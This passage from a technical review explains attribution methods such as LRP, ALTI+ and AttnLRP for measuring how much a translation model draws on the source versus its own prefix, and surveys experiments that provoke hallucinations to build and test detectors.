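Neither method directly gives a source share and a prefix share that add up to one. In a toy model whose score is a source number times a prefix number, here 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times input assigns 6 to each number, for a total of 12. Integrated gradients assigns amounts that always add up to the real score minus the baseline's score. With a baseline of 0 for both numbers, it assigns 3 to each, so the source share is 50%. With a baseline of 1 for the source and 0 for the prefix, it assigns 1.5 to the source and 4.5 to the prefix, which still total 6. The source share is now 25%, and nothing in the model determines which baseline is right.

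Negative contributions also make shares hard to interpret. If the source raises a score by 3 and the prefix lowers it by 2, the score is 1 and the shares are 300% and −200%. A researcher can take absolute values and divide each by their total, but this makes any set of numbers add up to one, including random ones.

Gradients are also noisy in deep networks. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the token with the highest attribution was part of the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question. Integrated gradients ranked such a token highest for 68% of the questions answered by Mixtral 8x7b, a decoder-only model, but for only 10% of those answered by Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder.

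### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Voita and colleagues chose layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) because it is designed to produce proportions. LRP treats the logit as a fixed amount of relevance and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Under its conservation rule, the total stays the same at every layer:

$$f = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(2)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

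A neuron $j$ with relevance $R_j$ sends $v_{ij}R_j$ to each of its inputs $i$, and the fractions $v_{ij}$ add up to one. Versions of LRP differ in how they set these fractions. Voita and colleagues use the alpha-beta rule. If $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ adds to neuron $j$, its activation multiplied by the connecting weight, the rule is

$$v_{ij} = \alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}}, \qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

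where $z_{ij}^{+}$ is $z_{ij}$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, $z_j^{+}$ is the sum of the positive terms, and the minus signs mark the same quantities for negative terms.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, only inputs that push the neuron up receive relevance. If three inputs add 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 0.4, they receive 0.3, 0.1 and 0. All relevance is then positive, so it can be read as a share, but this rule ignores evidence against the predicted token. Voita and colleagues also tried weighting positive and negative terms equally, but rejected this because they found the patterns in the resulting heatmaps unreasonable.

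The rule doesn't fit operations such as the softmax, which turns a head's raw scores into attention weights. The researchers approximate each of these operations with a linear function plus a constant and divide the constant equally among the inputs.

In an encoder-decoder, relevance starts at the top of the decoder. At each decoder layer some of it passes through cross-attention to the encoder, and from there to the source tokens. The rest ends up on the target prefix. With the logit rescaled to 1, the result at every step $t$ is

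$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

At the first step there is no prefix, so the source share is 1. In an English-French model, the source share fell as the translation got longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token, so a low share late in a sentence can be normal. Models trained on more data relied more on the source, so a threshold set for one model may not suit another.

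The equation does not always hold. LRP assigns some relevance to the network's biases, which are constants built into it, and that relevance never reaches a token. Achtibat and colleagues also prove that the rule breaks conservation where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, such as attention weights and value vectors. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025), this version of LRP restores the total artificially by normalising the relevance afterwards.

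Dividing the constant equally can also assign relevance to an input that is zero, and the next backward step then divides by a number close to zero. When Achtibat and colleagues treated the softmax this way in a question-answering example, relevance reached values around 10<sup>15</sup> and the heatmap looked like random noise. The problem seems to have been less severe in smaller translation models. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) applied Voita and colleagues' rules to English-Chinese and German-English models and obtained usable results.

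Xu and colleagues also measure how relevance is distributed within the source, regardless of the source's total share. For a source of $n$ tokens and an output of $T$ tokens, the normalised contribution of source token $i$ is

$$\bar{R}(x_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{n\,R_t(x_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_t(x_k)}$$

The values always average 1 across the source, so a token with a value of 3 contributes three times as much as it would under an even split. Xu and colleagues used this measure and the total source share to study provoked hallucinations.

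### ALTI+: one layer

ALTI+ is cheaper to compute than LRP, and Dale and colleagues chose it for their detector for this reason. It starts with an exact rewriting of what an attention block does. The block's output at position $i$ is

$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_{j} F_i(x_j) + b + x_i\Big), \qquad F_i(x_j) = \sum_h W_O^h\,\alpha_{ij}^h\,W_V^h\,x_j$$

Here $F_i(x_j)$ is the heads' total contribution from position $j$. For each head $h$, it includes the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}^h$ and the matrices $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, which transform the vector before and after the averaging. The separate $x_i$ term is the residual, $b$ is a bias and LN is layer normalisation.

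Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of its input. Once this number is fixed at the value it had when the model produced the output, the rest of the operation is linear apart from an added constant. ALTI+ can therefore apply the linear part, $L$, to each term separately:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \varepsilon, \qquad T_i(x_j) = \begin{cases} L(F_i(x_j)) & j \neq i\\ L(F_i(x_j)+x_i) & j = i\end{cases}$$

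The output is a sum of transformed vectors, one for each input, plus a constant $\varepsilon$. This sum accounts for both the sizes of the vectors and the residual.

The next step is to measure how much each vector contributes to the sum. An earlier method used the vector's length, but a long vector can point away from the output. Ordinary Euclidean length also squares every component, so the few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate it. ALTI+ instead uses the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors' components. The closer a transformed vector is to the output, the more it contributes:

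$$d_{ij} = \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert\tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert\tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

Suppose the output has a norm (the sum of the absolute values of its components) of 10, and three transformed vectors lie at distances of 4, 9 and 7 from it. Subtracting each distance from 10 gives 6, 1 and 3. Dividing these by their sum, which is also 10, gives contributions of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the first two vectors come from source tokens and the third comes from the target prefix, the source share in this layer is 0.7.

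A vector of zeros would be at a distance of exactly 10 from the output and contribute nothing. This is how ALTI+ discounts attention sinks with tiny value vectors. Vectors more than 10 away also score zero, including some that matter. For example, a vector that points in the same direction as the output but is three times as long is at a distance of 20. It scores zero, even though the other vectors must have cancelled most of it to produce the output.

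### ALTI+: the whole model

Each encoder layer has a matrix of contributions whose rows add up to one. Multiplying the matrices, as in attention rollout, traces the encoder's final vectors back to the source tokens. Continuing the example, suppose the first encoder vector is 80% source token A and 20% source token B, and the second is 40% A and 60% B. Token A then contributes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.52, and token B contributes 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.18. The total is still 0.7, because the encoder affects how the credit is divided among source tokens but not the source's total share.

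In a decoder layer, self-attention among the prefix positions comes before cross-attention, and its output is the residual in the cross-attention block. ALTI+ therefore divides the residual's contribution among the prefix positions in proportion to their self-attention contributions. If two prefix positions supplied 25% and 75% of the self-attention output, ALTI+ splits the residual's 0.3 into 0.075 and 0.225.

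From the second decoder layer upwards, the vectors at the prefix positions already contain information from the source, because lower layers added it. ALTI+ adds this indirect part to the direct part at each layer $l$:

$$R^{l}_{\text{source}} = C^{l}_{\text{prefix}}\,R^{l-1}_{\text{source}} + C^{l}_{\text{source}}$$

where $C^{l}_{\text{prefix}}$ holds the layer's contributions from the prefix positions and $C^{l}_{\text{source}}$ its direct contributions from the source tokens. If the direct source share is 0.7 at every position in two successive layers, the total after both is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. Even a direct share of 0.2 per layer gives a total of 0.74 after six layers, since only 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 0.26, remains with the prefix. Source shares from models of different depths are therefore hard to compare.

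In ALTI+, as in LRP, the source and prefix shares add up to one. But ALTI+ counts the start-of-output marker as part of the prefix, so the source share can be less than one even for the first word.

### From tokens to a sentence score

Let $r_{ij}$ be the contribution of source token $j$ to output token $i$, with $n$ source tokens and $m$ output tokens. The sentence score that Dale and colleagues use, the average source contribution over the output, is then

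$$\text{ALTI} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_{ij}$$

Averaging makes short hallucinations hard to detect. If supported tokens have a source share of 0.6 and hallucinated ones 0.2, a fully hallucinated sentence scores 0.2, but a ten-token sentence with two hallucinated tokens scores 0.52. Dale and colleagues suggest this is one reason the score works best for identifying fully detached hallucinations.

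Some examples from *HalOmi*, the multilingual dataset by Dale and colleagues, show the same pattern. A correct Spanish translation of a sentence about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia scored 0.64. When the model turned a timestamp into a statement about a social security bill, the output scored 0.23. "Bye," became "Hasta luego, amigo." The added "amigo" is a hallucination, but the translation scored 0.58, the same as a correct translation of ":::Jeez."

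To score individual words, a detector can use the source share of each output token without averaging. This share tends to be low at the ends of words, because the beginning of a word often determines the rest, so a detector that flags single tokens must account for each token's position in its word. Dale and colleagues also use the largest contribution from any one source token, which is high when the model focuses on a particular source word.

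To find omissions, Dale and colleagues transpose the calculation. They ask how much the model used each source token, and average over the source instead of the output:

$$\text{ALTI}^{T} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_{ij} = \frac{m}{n}\,\text{ALTI}$$

The second equality holds because both scores are the sum of the same table, divided by different numbers. The published examples fit this. "Kemet.", which the model copied unchanged, scores 0.69 on both measures. When the model translated only the first of two sentences, ALTI was 0.56 and the transposed score was 0.29, as expected if the output had about half as many tokens as the source.

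Among translations without hallucinations, the transposed score correctly ranked 77% of pairs by the severity of their omissions, averaged across the language directions. Plain ALTI ranked 48% correctly, which is no better than guessing. Since the two scores differ only by the length ratio $m/n$, much of the improvement probably comes from output length. Dale and colleagues did not test the length ratio alone, which would have been a useful comparison and requires much less computation. Unlike a length ratio, though, the contributions can show which source words are missing.

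### How well ALTI+ has been checked

Nobody knows the true source share, so a measured one can't be verified directly. Ferrando and colleagues checked whether the cross-attention contributions link each output word to the source word it translates. They measured alignment error rate, where lower is better, on 508 German-English sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. In the fifth of the model's six layers, the error was 38.8 for their method and 47.7 for raw attention weights. Two earlier methods based on vector length had errors of 41.4 and 42.5.

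This is a clear improvement over attention, but it supports only part of the method. The test used a single layer, so it didn't check the multiplication across layers. It also compared source words only with one another, so the split between source and prefix could be badly wrong without affecting the result. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with human alignments doesn't guarantee that the scores faithfully describe the model.

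Deletion tests are closer to what a detector needs. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà compared the original ALTI, which covers encoder-only models, with other methods by removing the tokens that each ranked highest and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. ALTI did better than the gradient methods for all three models and four datasets. But these models classified sentences or chose between singular and plural verbs, and had no target prefix.

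LRP and ALTI+ also seem to disagree about the end-of-sentence token. With LRP, Voita and colleagues found that this token contributed more to the translation than any other source position. In Xu and colleagues' ordinary translations, it averaged 11.2% of the source contribution, more than three times an even share for sources of 30 tokens. Ferrando and colleagues report that it contributed almost nothing in cross-attention. The results come from different models, and LRP also follows relevance through the encoder, where other positions can absorb information from this token. Even so, a finding that a model ignored the source words and relied on the end-of-sentence token may depend on the attribution method.

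ALTI+ leaves out several parts of the model:

- It skips the feed-forward networks, which Achtibat and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe as the place where language models store factual knowledge.
- It takes the attention weights as given, and so ignores what caused the model to attend to one word rather than another.
- It stops at the decoder's last vector, before the model converts this into a score for each word in the vocabulary. It therefore can't separate what supported the chosen word from what supported its rivals.

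The first omission matters most for hallucinations, because ALTI+ assigns no share of the credit to what the model learned in training. If a stock sentence about friendly hotel staff comes largely from patterns stored in the feed-forward networks, ALTI+ still divides all of the credit between the source and the prefix.

The score also varies between languages. In Ferrando and colleagues' multilingual model, the source contribution was much lower for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. They suggest that the model is closer to hallucinating when the prefix is in a language it knows poorly. This may be right, but they did not check the translations for hallucinations. A single threshold for all languages would probably flag far more Zulu translations than French ones.

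### Decoder-only models

In a decoder-only model, the instructions, formatting markers and sometimes sample translations receive credit as well as the source and the prefix. If the source gets 30% of the credit, the prefix 30%, the instructions 20% and the first token 20%, the source's share is 30% of the total but 50% of the credit that goes to the source and prefix. A researcher has to choose one of these two ways of calculating the share and use it consistently.

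*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, a 2024 study of Llama 2 and the translation model Tower, measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output. Earlier sample translations contributed more than later ones, and the source side of each sample contributed more than its translation. A low contribution from the actual source was especially predictive of hallucinations in which the model copied one of the samples. Comparing only the source with the model's own prefix would leave out the samples, where the copied text came from.

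ALTI-Logit adapts ALTI to decoder-only models. It divides the logit of a particular token, and gives the feed-forward networks a separate share instead of leaving them out:

$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_l \tilde{R}^{\,l} = \text{logit}$$

The first sum covers the input tokens and the second covers the feed-forward network in each layer. Arras and colleagues extended the method to Llama models, but it still takes the attention weights as given and doesn't trace the feed-forward shares back to the tokens that triggered them.

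AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, follows relevance through the attention weights as well. Suppose that a model has just written "Mr." and a head therefore attends to a surname in the source. A method that takes the weights as given credits the surname for what the head brings in. AttnLRP also gives some credit to "Mr.", because it helped to direct the attention. It uses these rules:

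- When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each of them gets half of the relevance.
- Layer normalisation passes relevance back unchanged.
- For the softmax, a raw attention score $x_i$ with attention weight $s_i$ receives $x_i\,(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j)$, where $R_i$ is the relevance that has reached that weight.

AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. Relevance can also be negative. AttnLRP therefore doesn't directly give a source share between 0 and 1, and a detector built on it would need a convention for computing one, such as counting only positive relevance.

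Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by deleting tokens from Wikipedia text given to Llama 2, once starting with the most relevant tokens and once with the least relevant. A good attribution method produces a large gap between the two runs. The gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP and 7.85 for LRP with fixed attention weights. Integrated gradients scored 4.05, gradient times input 0.18 and attention rollout −3.49, which is worse than the −0.07 for random attributions.

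However, the ranking differs between models. Arras and colleagues used sentences in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, so the verb's subject should receive the most credit. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank of the subject, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
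| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, fixed attention weights | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient times input | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. In the Llama examples, ALTI-Logit assigned a lot of credit to the marker that begins the text, which would distort a measure of the source's share. Anyone using source contributions in a new model should first test several attribution methods on that model.

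Later work has found problems with the rules themselves. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. For example, if a network computes $(a \times b) \times c$, the equal split gives a quarter of the relevance to $a$, a quarter to $b$ and half to $c$. If it computes $a \times (b \times c)$, $a$ gets half instead. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore the positional encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens, and that this also breaks conservation.

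These scores have become easier to compute. Arras and colleagues prove that a slightly modified form of gradient times input gives exactly the same results as LRP and AttnLRP, so standard software can compute them in a single backward pass for each predicted token. This was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software. *Always Keep Your Promises*, a 2025 paper, applies LRP to the graph of basic operations that standard software already records, so each architecture doesn't need new code. Researchers have also begun to use relevance while a model is writing, not just to explain finished outputs. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) does this with AttnLRP in models that take more than text as input.

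## Experiments that provoke hallucinations on purpose

Natural hallucinations are too rare to collect in large numbers by reading ordinary output. At a rate of 0.02%, someone would have to check about 5,000 translations to find one. Before annotated collections appeared in 2022, researchers therefore mostly studied induced hallucinations, which they provoked by altering the source, the target prefix or the training data. When a model translates a sentence well but hallucinates on an altered version, researchers can also compare the two cases without a difference in topic explaining what changed inside the model.

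### One inserted token

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, a paper that later work cites under the name of its co-author Katherine Lee, provoked translations that had nothing to do with the source by inserting a single token into it. They mainly used recurrent networks, the type of model that transformers replaced. Their procedure relies on BLEU, a score for how many words and short word sequences two texts share, which they adjusted to give credit for any words in common. It has three steps:

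1. Translate a sentence, and keep it only if the translation has an adjusted BLEU above 0.09 against a human reference.
2. Insert one token into the source and translate it again.
3. Count the new translation as a hallucination if its adjusted BLEU against the first translation is below 0.01.

According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of this work, the method provoked hallucinations in 73% of German-English test sentences when the model always chose the most probable next token, and in 48% with beam search, which keeps several candidate translations open at once. A very small transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the method searches for a token that breaks the translation.

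Agarwal and colleagues also found that when the model hallucinated, its attention stayed on the same few source tokens, often the final punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker. Several of the attention scores described earlier came from this observation. But the evidence was a set of attention plots from recurrent networks, which couldn't show how often the pattern also occurs in good translations.

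The third step of the procedure detects any drastic change in the output, whether or not the new text is detached from the source. Some of the outputs it caught had stopped early, which counts as omission in this report, and others had remained largely in German. Later experiments also compared two translations, and most of them also lack human labels.

### Memorised examples and noisy training data

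In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) suspected that some sentences provoke hallucinations so easily because the model has memorised them. To measure memorisation, they trained ten transformers on different random subsets of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. A pair's memorisation value is the average quality of its translation by models trained on that pair, minus the average quality by models that were not.

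They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones, and inserted each of 30 common words at the beginning of each sentence. At least one insertion provoked a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only 1 of the random ones. In total, 431 insertions provoked hallucinations in the memorised sentences, compared with 1 in the random ones.

The size of the difference depends on the measure of translation quality. The figures above use chrF, which compares short sequences of characters. With BLEU, the counts were 42 and 2 sentences, and with exact match to the reference, they were 8 and 4. The memorised sentences were also unusual in other ways. One was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam.", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble." An inserted word may disrupt the translation of such a sentence because it is short and repetitive, and a short translation can lose all its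 overlap with the original more easily than a long one. Raunak and colleagues noted that the two groups looked different but left a quantitative comparison to later work.

Attention was more concentrated for memorised sentences than for random ones. Its average entropy was 1.85, against 2.70 for the random sentences, and the last source token received 35% of the attention instead of 25%. These averages cover all the sentences in each group, including those for which no insertion caused a hallucination. The attention pattern can therefore look deficient even when the model handles the unaltered sentence well.

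Their other experiment left the test sentences alone and corrupted the training data. They added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs, about 12% of the total, and varied how often the same sources and targets recurred. They then checked the translations of 21 German sentences by hand:

| Mismatched pairs added | Hallucinations | Repetitive outputs | Copies of a training sentence | BLEU on an ordinary test set |
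|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.65 |
| All sources and targets different | 7 | 0 | 0 | 33.75 |
| Different sources, same 21 targets | 9 | 1 | 8 | 33.26 |
| Same 21 sources, different targets | Not reported | 16 | 0 | 34.03 |

With 21 recurring targets, the model learned to produce them as translations of sources it had never seen. It translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future as a football player's remark about a victory. With 21 recurring sources, each paired with a thousand unrelated translations, the model tended to fall into loops. This is less surprising than it looks in the table, since the test sentences were those same 21 sources. The effects were weaker in the opposite translation direction, with figures of 3, 2 and 10 instead of 7, 9 and 16.

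The last column matters most for anyone running a translation system, because it shows that the noise barely changed the score on ordinary text. A standard quality test would therefore not have revealed the problem. The copied sentences are also a problem for detectors based on output probability, because a model may well assign a high probability to a sentence that appeared a thousand times in its training data.

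The noise could also spread, because developers often train new models on the translations of existing ones. Raunak and colleagues used their models to generate such training data and automatically estimated how many hallucinations it contained. They found 41 suspicious pairs in the original data, 120 in the translations by the noise-free model, and 688 in those by the model with 21 recurring targets. They did not train further models on the generated data.

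### Altering the target prefix

Voita and colleagues used LRP to measure how much the prediction drew on the source compared with the prefix, which none of the experiments above measured. They gave an English-French model the source sentence but replaced the target prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, then measured how much the source contributed to the model's preferred next token.

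The source contribution fell sharply at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was only one token long. The contributions were also spread widely over the source, and their entropy stayed high and roughly constant through the sentence. With a correct prefix, the entropy rises over the first two-thirds of the translation and then falls.

Voita and colleagues also tested whether the way a model is trained makes it vulnerable to a bad prefix. A translation model is normally trained only on correct prefixes, but in use it must continue its own output, mistakes included. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Minimum risk training avoids it by having the model produce whole translations during training and penalising those that differ from the reference. Earlier work had found that this reduces hallucinations. When given unrelated prefixes, the model with minimum risk training had the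 highest and most focused source contribution of the models compared. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the source contribution, while doing the same to source words lowered it.

These results show that a fluent but irrelevant prefix can outweigh the source's influence on the model. But the researchers took the prefix at each step from the unrelated sentence, so the model never continued from its own predictions and produced no text they could check for hallucinations. They inferred from the fall in source contribution alone that the model had entered a "hallucination mode," so the experiment can't show that low source contribution predicts hallucination.

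Ferrando and colleagues tested something closer to a real failure. They added the token for an unknown word to the prefix of their German-English model and let it write the rest of the translation. They counted the disturbed translation as a hallucination if it scored at most 3 BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the undisturbed one scored at least 20. ALTI+ gave a clearly lower source contribution for the hallucinations than for the undisturbed translations.

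The model now generated the text itself, but the researchers had again altered the prefix, the part of the input whose influence they expected to grow. They also drew two conclusions from the result, and one experiment can't fully support both. They expected any good attribution method to show the source's contribution falling during hallucination, so they counted the fall in favour of ALTI+. They then took the same fall as confirmation that the model was ignoring the source.

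### Three hypotheses and 2,200 corrupted sources

Xu and colleagues set out three hypotheses about how a hallucinating model uses its source:

- **Low source contribution:** the model relies too much on the target prefix and too little on the source. This is the hypothesis that Voita and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues examined.
- **Local source contribution:** the model relies on a small subset of the source tokens, as in the attention plots of 2018.
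- **Static source contribution:** the distribution of contributions over the source hardly changes from one output token to the next.

These properties don't always occur together. A model could rely heavily on one source word throughout, which would be local and static but not low. It could also draw equally on every source word at every step, which would be static but not local.

To test them, the researchers took 50,000 English-Chinese sentence pairs from the training data and altered only the English. They deleted characters with a probability of 0.1, capitalised the first letters of words with the same probability, or inserted a token at the beginning. They counted a new translation as a hallucination if it scored below 0.03 against the original translation, on a BLEU scale of 0 to 1, and the original translation scored above 0.3 against the reference. They excluded outputs that copied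 the source. This left 623 hallucinations from misspelling, 270 from capitalisation and 1,307 from insertion, each paired with a good translation of the unaltered sentence.

In one pair, the source was about Republicans abroad not holding their own election. With a few letters missing from the source, the Chinese output became a notice that administrators may keep or delete comments, which resembles standard web forum text.

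The result contradicted the hypothesis that hallucinations have a low source contribution. On average, the source contribution was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations. The end-of-sentence token supplied 10.8% of the source contribution in the hallucinations, slightly less than in the good translations.

The evidence for the other two hypotheses was stronger. To test the local one, the researchers calculated the share of source tokens whose normalised contribution exceeds a threshold, and found that it was lower in hallucinations. Normalised contributions average 1, so if one of ten tokens has 5.5 and the others 0.5 each, only a tenth of them exceed a threshold of 0.8, whereas all of them would if the contributions were equal. In hallucinations, the source contributions were concentrated near the beginning of the source, even when the misspellings were at random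 positions. Good translations drew more on the end.

### Staticity

To test the static hypothesis, Xu and colleagues defined a score called source contribution staticity. They divide the output into consecutive segments of $k$ tokens and average the source contributions within each. If $\mathbf{c}_m$ is the list of averages for segment $m$ and there are $M$ segments, the score is

$$s_k = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\frac{\mathbf{c}_m\cdot\mathbf{c}_{m+1}}{\lVert\mathbf{c}_m\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}_{m+1}\rVert}$$

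Each term is the cosine similarity of two neighbouring segments. It is 1 if they draw on the source tokens in the same proportions, and 0 if they draw on entirely different tokens.

Suppose a source has three tokens, and consider three consecutive steps from the middle of a faithful translation and of a hallucination:

| Source token | Faithful, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Hallucinated, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
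|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With $k=1$, each step is its own segment. For the first two steps of the faithful translation, the products add up to 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.13. Both lists have a squared length of 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.38, so the similarity is 0.13 / 0.38, or 0.34. The next pair gives the same value, so the staticity is 0.34. In the hallucination, the products add up to 0.33 and the squared lengths are 0.38 and 0.30, which gives $0.33 / \sqrt{0.38 \times 0.30}$, or about 0.98.

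The source contribution is 0.8 at every step in both cases, so a detector using only this total could not tell them apart. Halving all the numbers in either half of the table would halve the source contribution and leave the staticity unchanged.

Longer segments help detect repetition. If a looping output draws alternately on two source tokens, with contributions of (0.7, 0.1), (0.1, 0.7) and so on, $s_1$ is only 0.28. With $k=2$, every segment averages (0.4, 0.4), so the staticity is 1.

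The next table compares hallucinations with their paired good translations. The researchers separated hallucinations with repeated phrases from the more fluent ones. Each value is the difference between the averages, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Method | Repetitive hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens above the threshold | LRP | −1.05 | −1.13 |
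| Share of source tokens above the threshold | Attention | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Staticity | LRP | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| Staticity | Attention | +1.92 | −1.10 |

With LRP, both patterns appear in both groups, and staticity separates hallucinations from good translations by a wide margin. With attention weights, the signs reverse for fluent hallucinations, the kind most likely to mislead a reader. The differences in the first two rows are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the threshold that maximized each one.

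In this comparison, every hallucination came from an altered source and every good translation from an unaltered one, so either the failure or the odd spelling could have changed the scores. The right control would have been altered sentences that the model still translated well. Xu and colleagues did not report such a group, but they did test their findings on unaltered text.

### From provoked to natural hallucinations

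A neural network with fewer than 400 parameters was trained on about 1,000 examples, roughly half of them provoked hallucinations. Its inputs were the staticity for several segment lengths and the normalised contributions of the first and last few source tokens, but not the total source contribution.

For the test, the researchers translated EU legislation from German and TED talks into Chinese, both unlike the models' training data. They mostly selected outputs with poor automatic scores, and three bilingual annotators judged each one. Hallucinations, meaning outputs with large segments unrelated to the source, made up 189 of the 423 German-English translations and 111 of the 408 English-Chinese ones. The ROC AUCs were as follows:

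| Detector | German-English | English-Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| LRP features | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| LRP features without staticity | 0.766 | 0.800 |
| LRP features without token contributions | 0.927 | 0.961 |
| The same features from attention weights | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| Output probability | 0.377 | 0.498 |
| COMET-QE, a quality estimation model | 0.824 | 0.894 |
| LASER, which compares sentence vectors | 0.895 | 0.753 |
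| XLM-R, fine-tuned on synthetic hallucinations | 0.456 | 0.933 |

The detector learned from provoked failures and worked on natural ones, so staticity can't just be a side effect of typing errors. In the ablation, removing staticity lowers the AUC by about 0.15. Removing the token contributions hardly changes the AUC, and even raises it slightly for German-English, so the local hypothesis adds little to the static one for ranking outputs. The token contributions did, however, raise the German-English F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, from 74.4 to 81.2.

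Such transfer is not automatic. The researchers trained XLM-R on about 300,000 artificial examples, including sources paired with random translations, and it did well on the TED talks but worse than guessing on the legislation. Output probability also did worse than guessing on the legislation, where it was low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common ones. Seq-Logprob, which also measures a model's confidence, did far better on Guerreiro and colleagues' German-English translations, so confidence is not always this misleading.

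The LRP detector also missed some hallucinations in which the model had mistranslated a long stretch of rare or unfamiliar words. One such source text was a clause in all capitals about goods sent to an exhibition. The detector raised false alarms most often on translations that made no sense but still followed the source phrase by phrase, and next most often on incomplete translations.

A harder test used 10,000 ordinary English news sentences, where hallucinations should be rare. Of the 20 translations that the LRP detector ranked as most suspicious, nine (45%) were hallucinations. XLM-R did equally well, and LASER found seven. Combining detectors improved precision. When the researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of the sentences, LRP and LASER agreed on nine translations, eight of which (89%) were hallucinations. Nobody read the thousands of unflagged translations, so the share of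 hallucinations the detectors missed is unknown.

### Why the experiments disagree about source contribution

| Experiment | What the researchers altered | Who wrote the text | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | The whole target prefix | The prefix came from another sentence | Much lower |
| Ferrando and colleagues | One token in the prefix | The model, after that token | Lower |
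| Xu and colleagues | The source | The model | About 0.1 higher |

The results are compatible if different faults lead to hallucination in different ways. An unrelated prefix is fluent text that a model can continue while drawing little on the source. When the source is corrupted, the output begins with no prefix, so the corrupted source has to start the hallucination. An attribution method should then assign the source a substantial contribution. This contribution measures influence, and a misspelled word can strongly influence a translation without supporting any of it.

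Contributions within the source were also diffuse with random prefixes but concentrated with corrupted sources. A detector that looks for concentration could therefore miss hallucinations caused by a random prefix, and one that looks for low source contribution could miss those in which the model relies on a single source word. The type of alteration may not explain the whole difference, because the experiments also used different language pairs, attribution methods and amounts of training data. Voita and colleagues' model had a million training pairs, against 18 million for Xu and colleagues' English-Chinese model.

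Experiments that provoke hallucinations are useful for refuting general claims. Xu and colleagues' experiment, for example, showed that not every hallucination comes with a low source contribution. Such experiments can also establish causes, since the researcher knows what changed. They can't show how common a mechanism is in ordinary use, because the researcher chose the alteration. Even if half of all natural hallucinations began with a bad prefix, an experiment with misspelled sources would not reveal it.

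Some of the alterations do resemble natural triggers. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that quotation marks, web addresses and capitalized words often appear in sources that lead language models to hallucinate. But the triggers depend on the language pair. Of 2,178 English sentences that caused hallucinations when translated into Chinese, only 5 to 19 also did so in each of the other target languages. An alteration that reliably causes hallucinations in one system may therefore be weak evidence of how another will behave.

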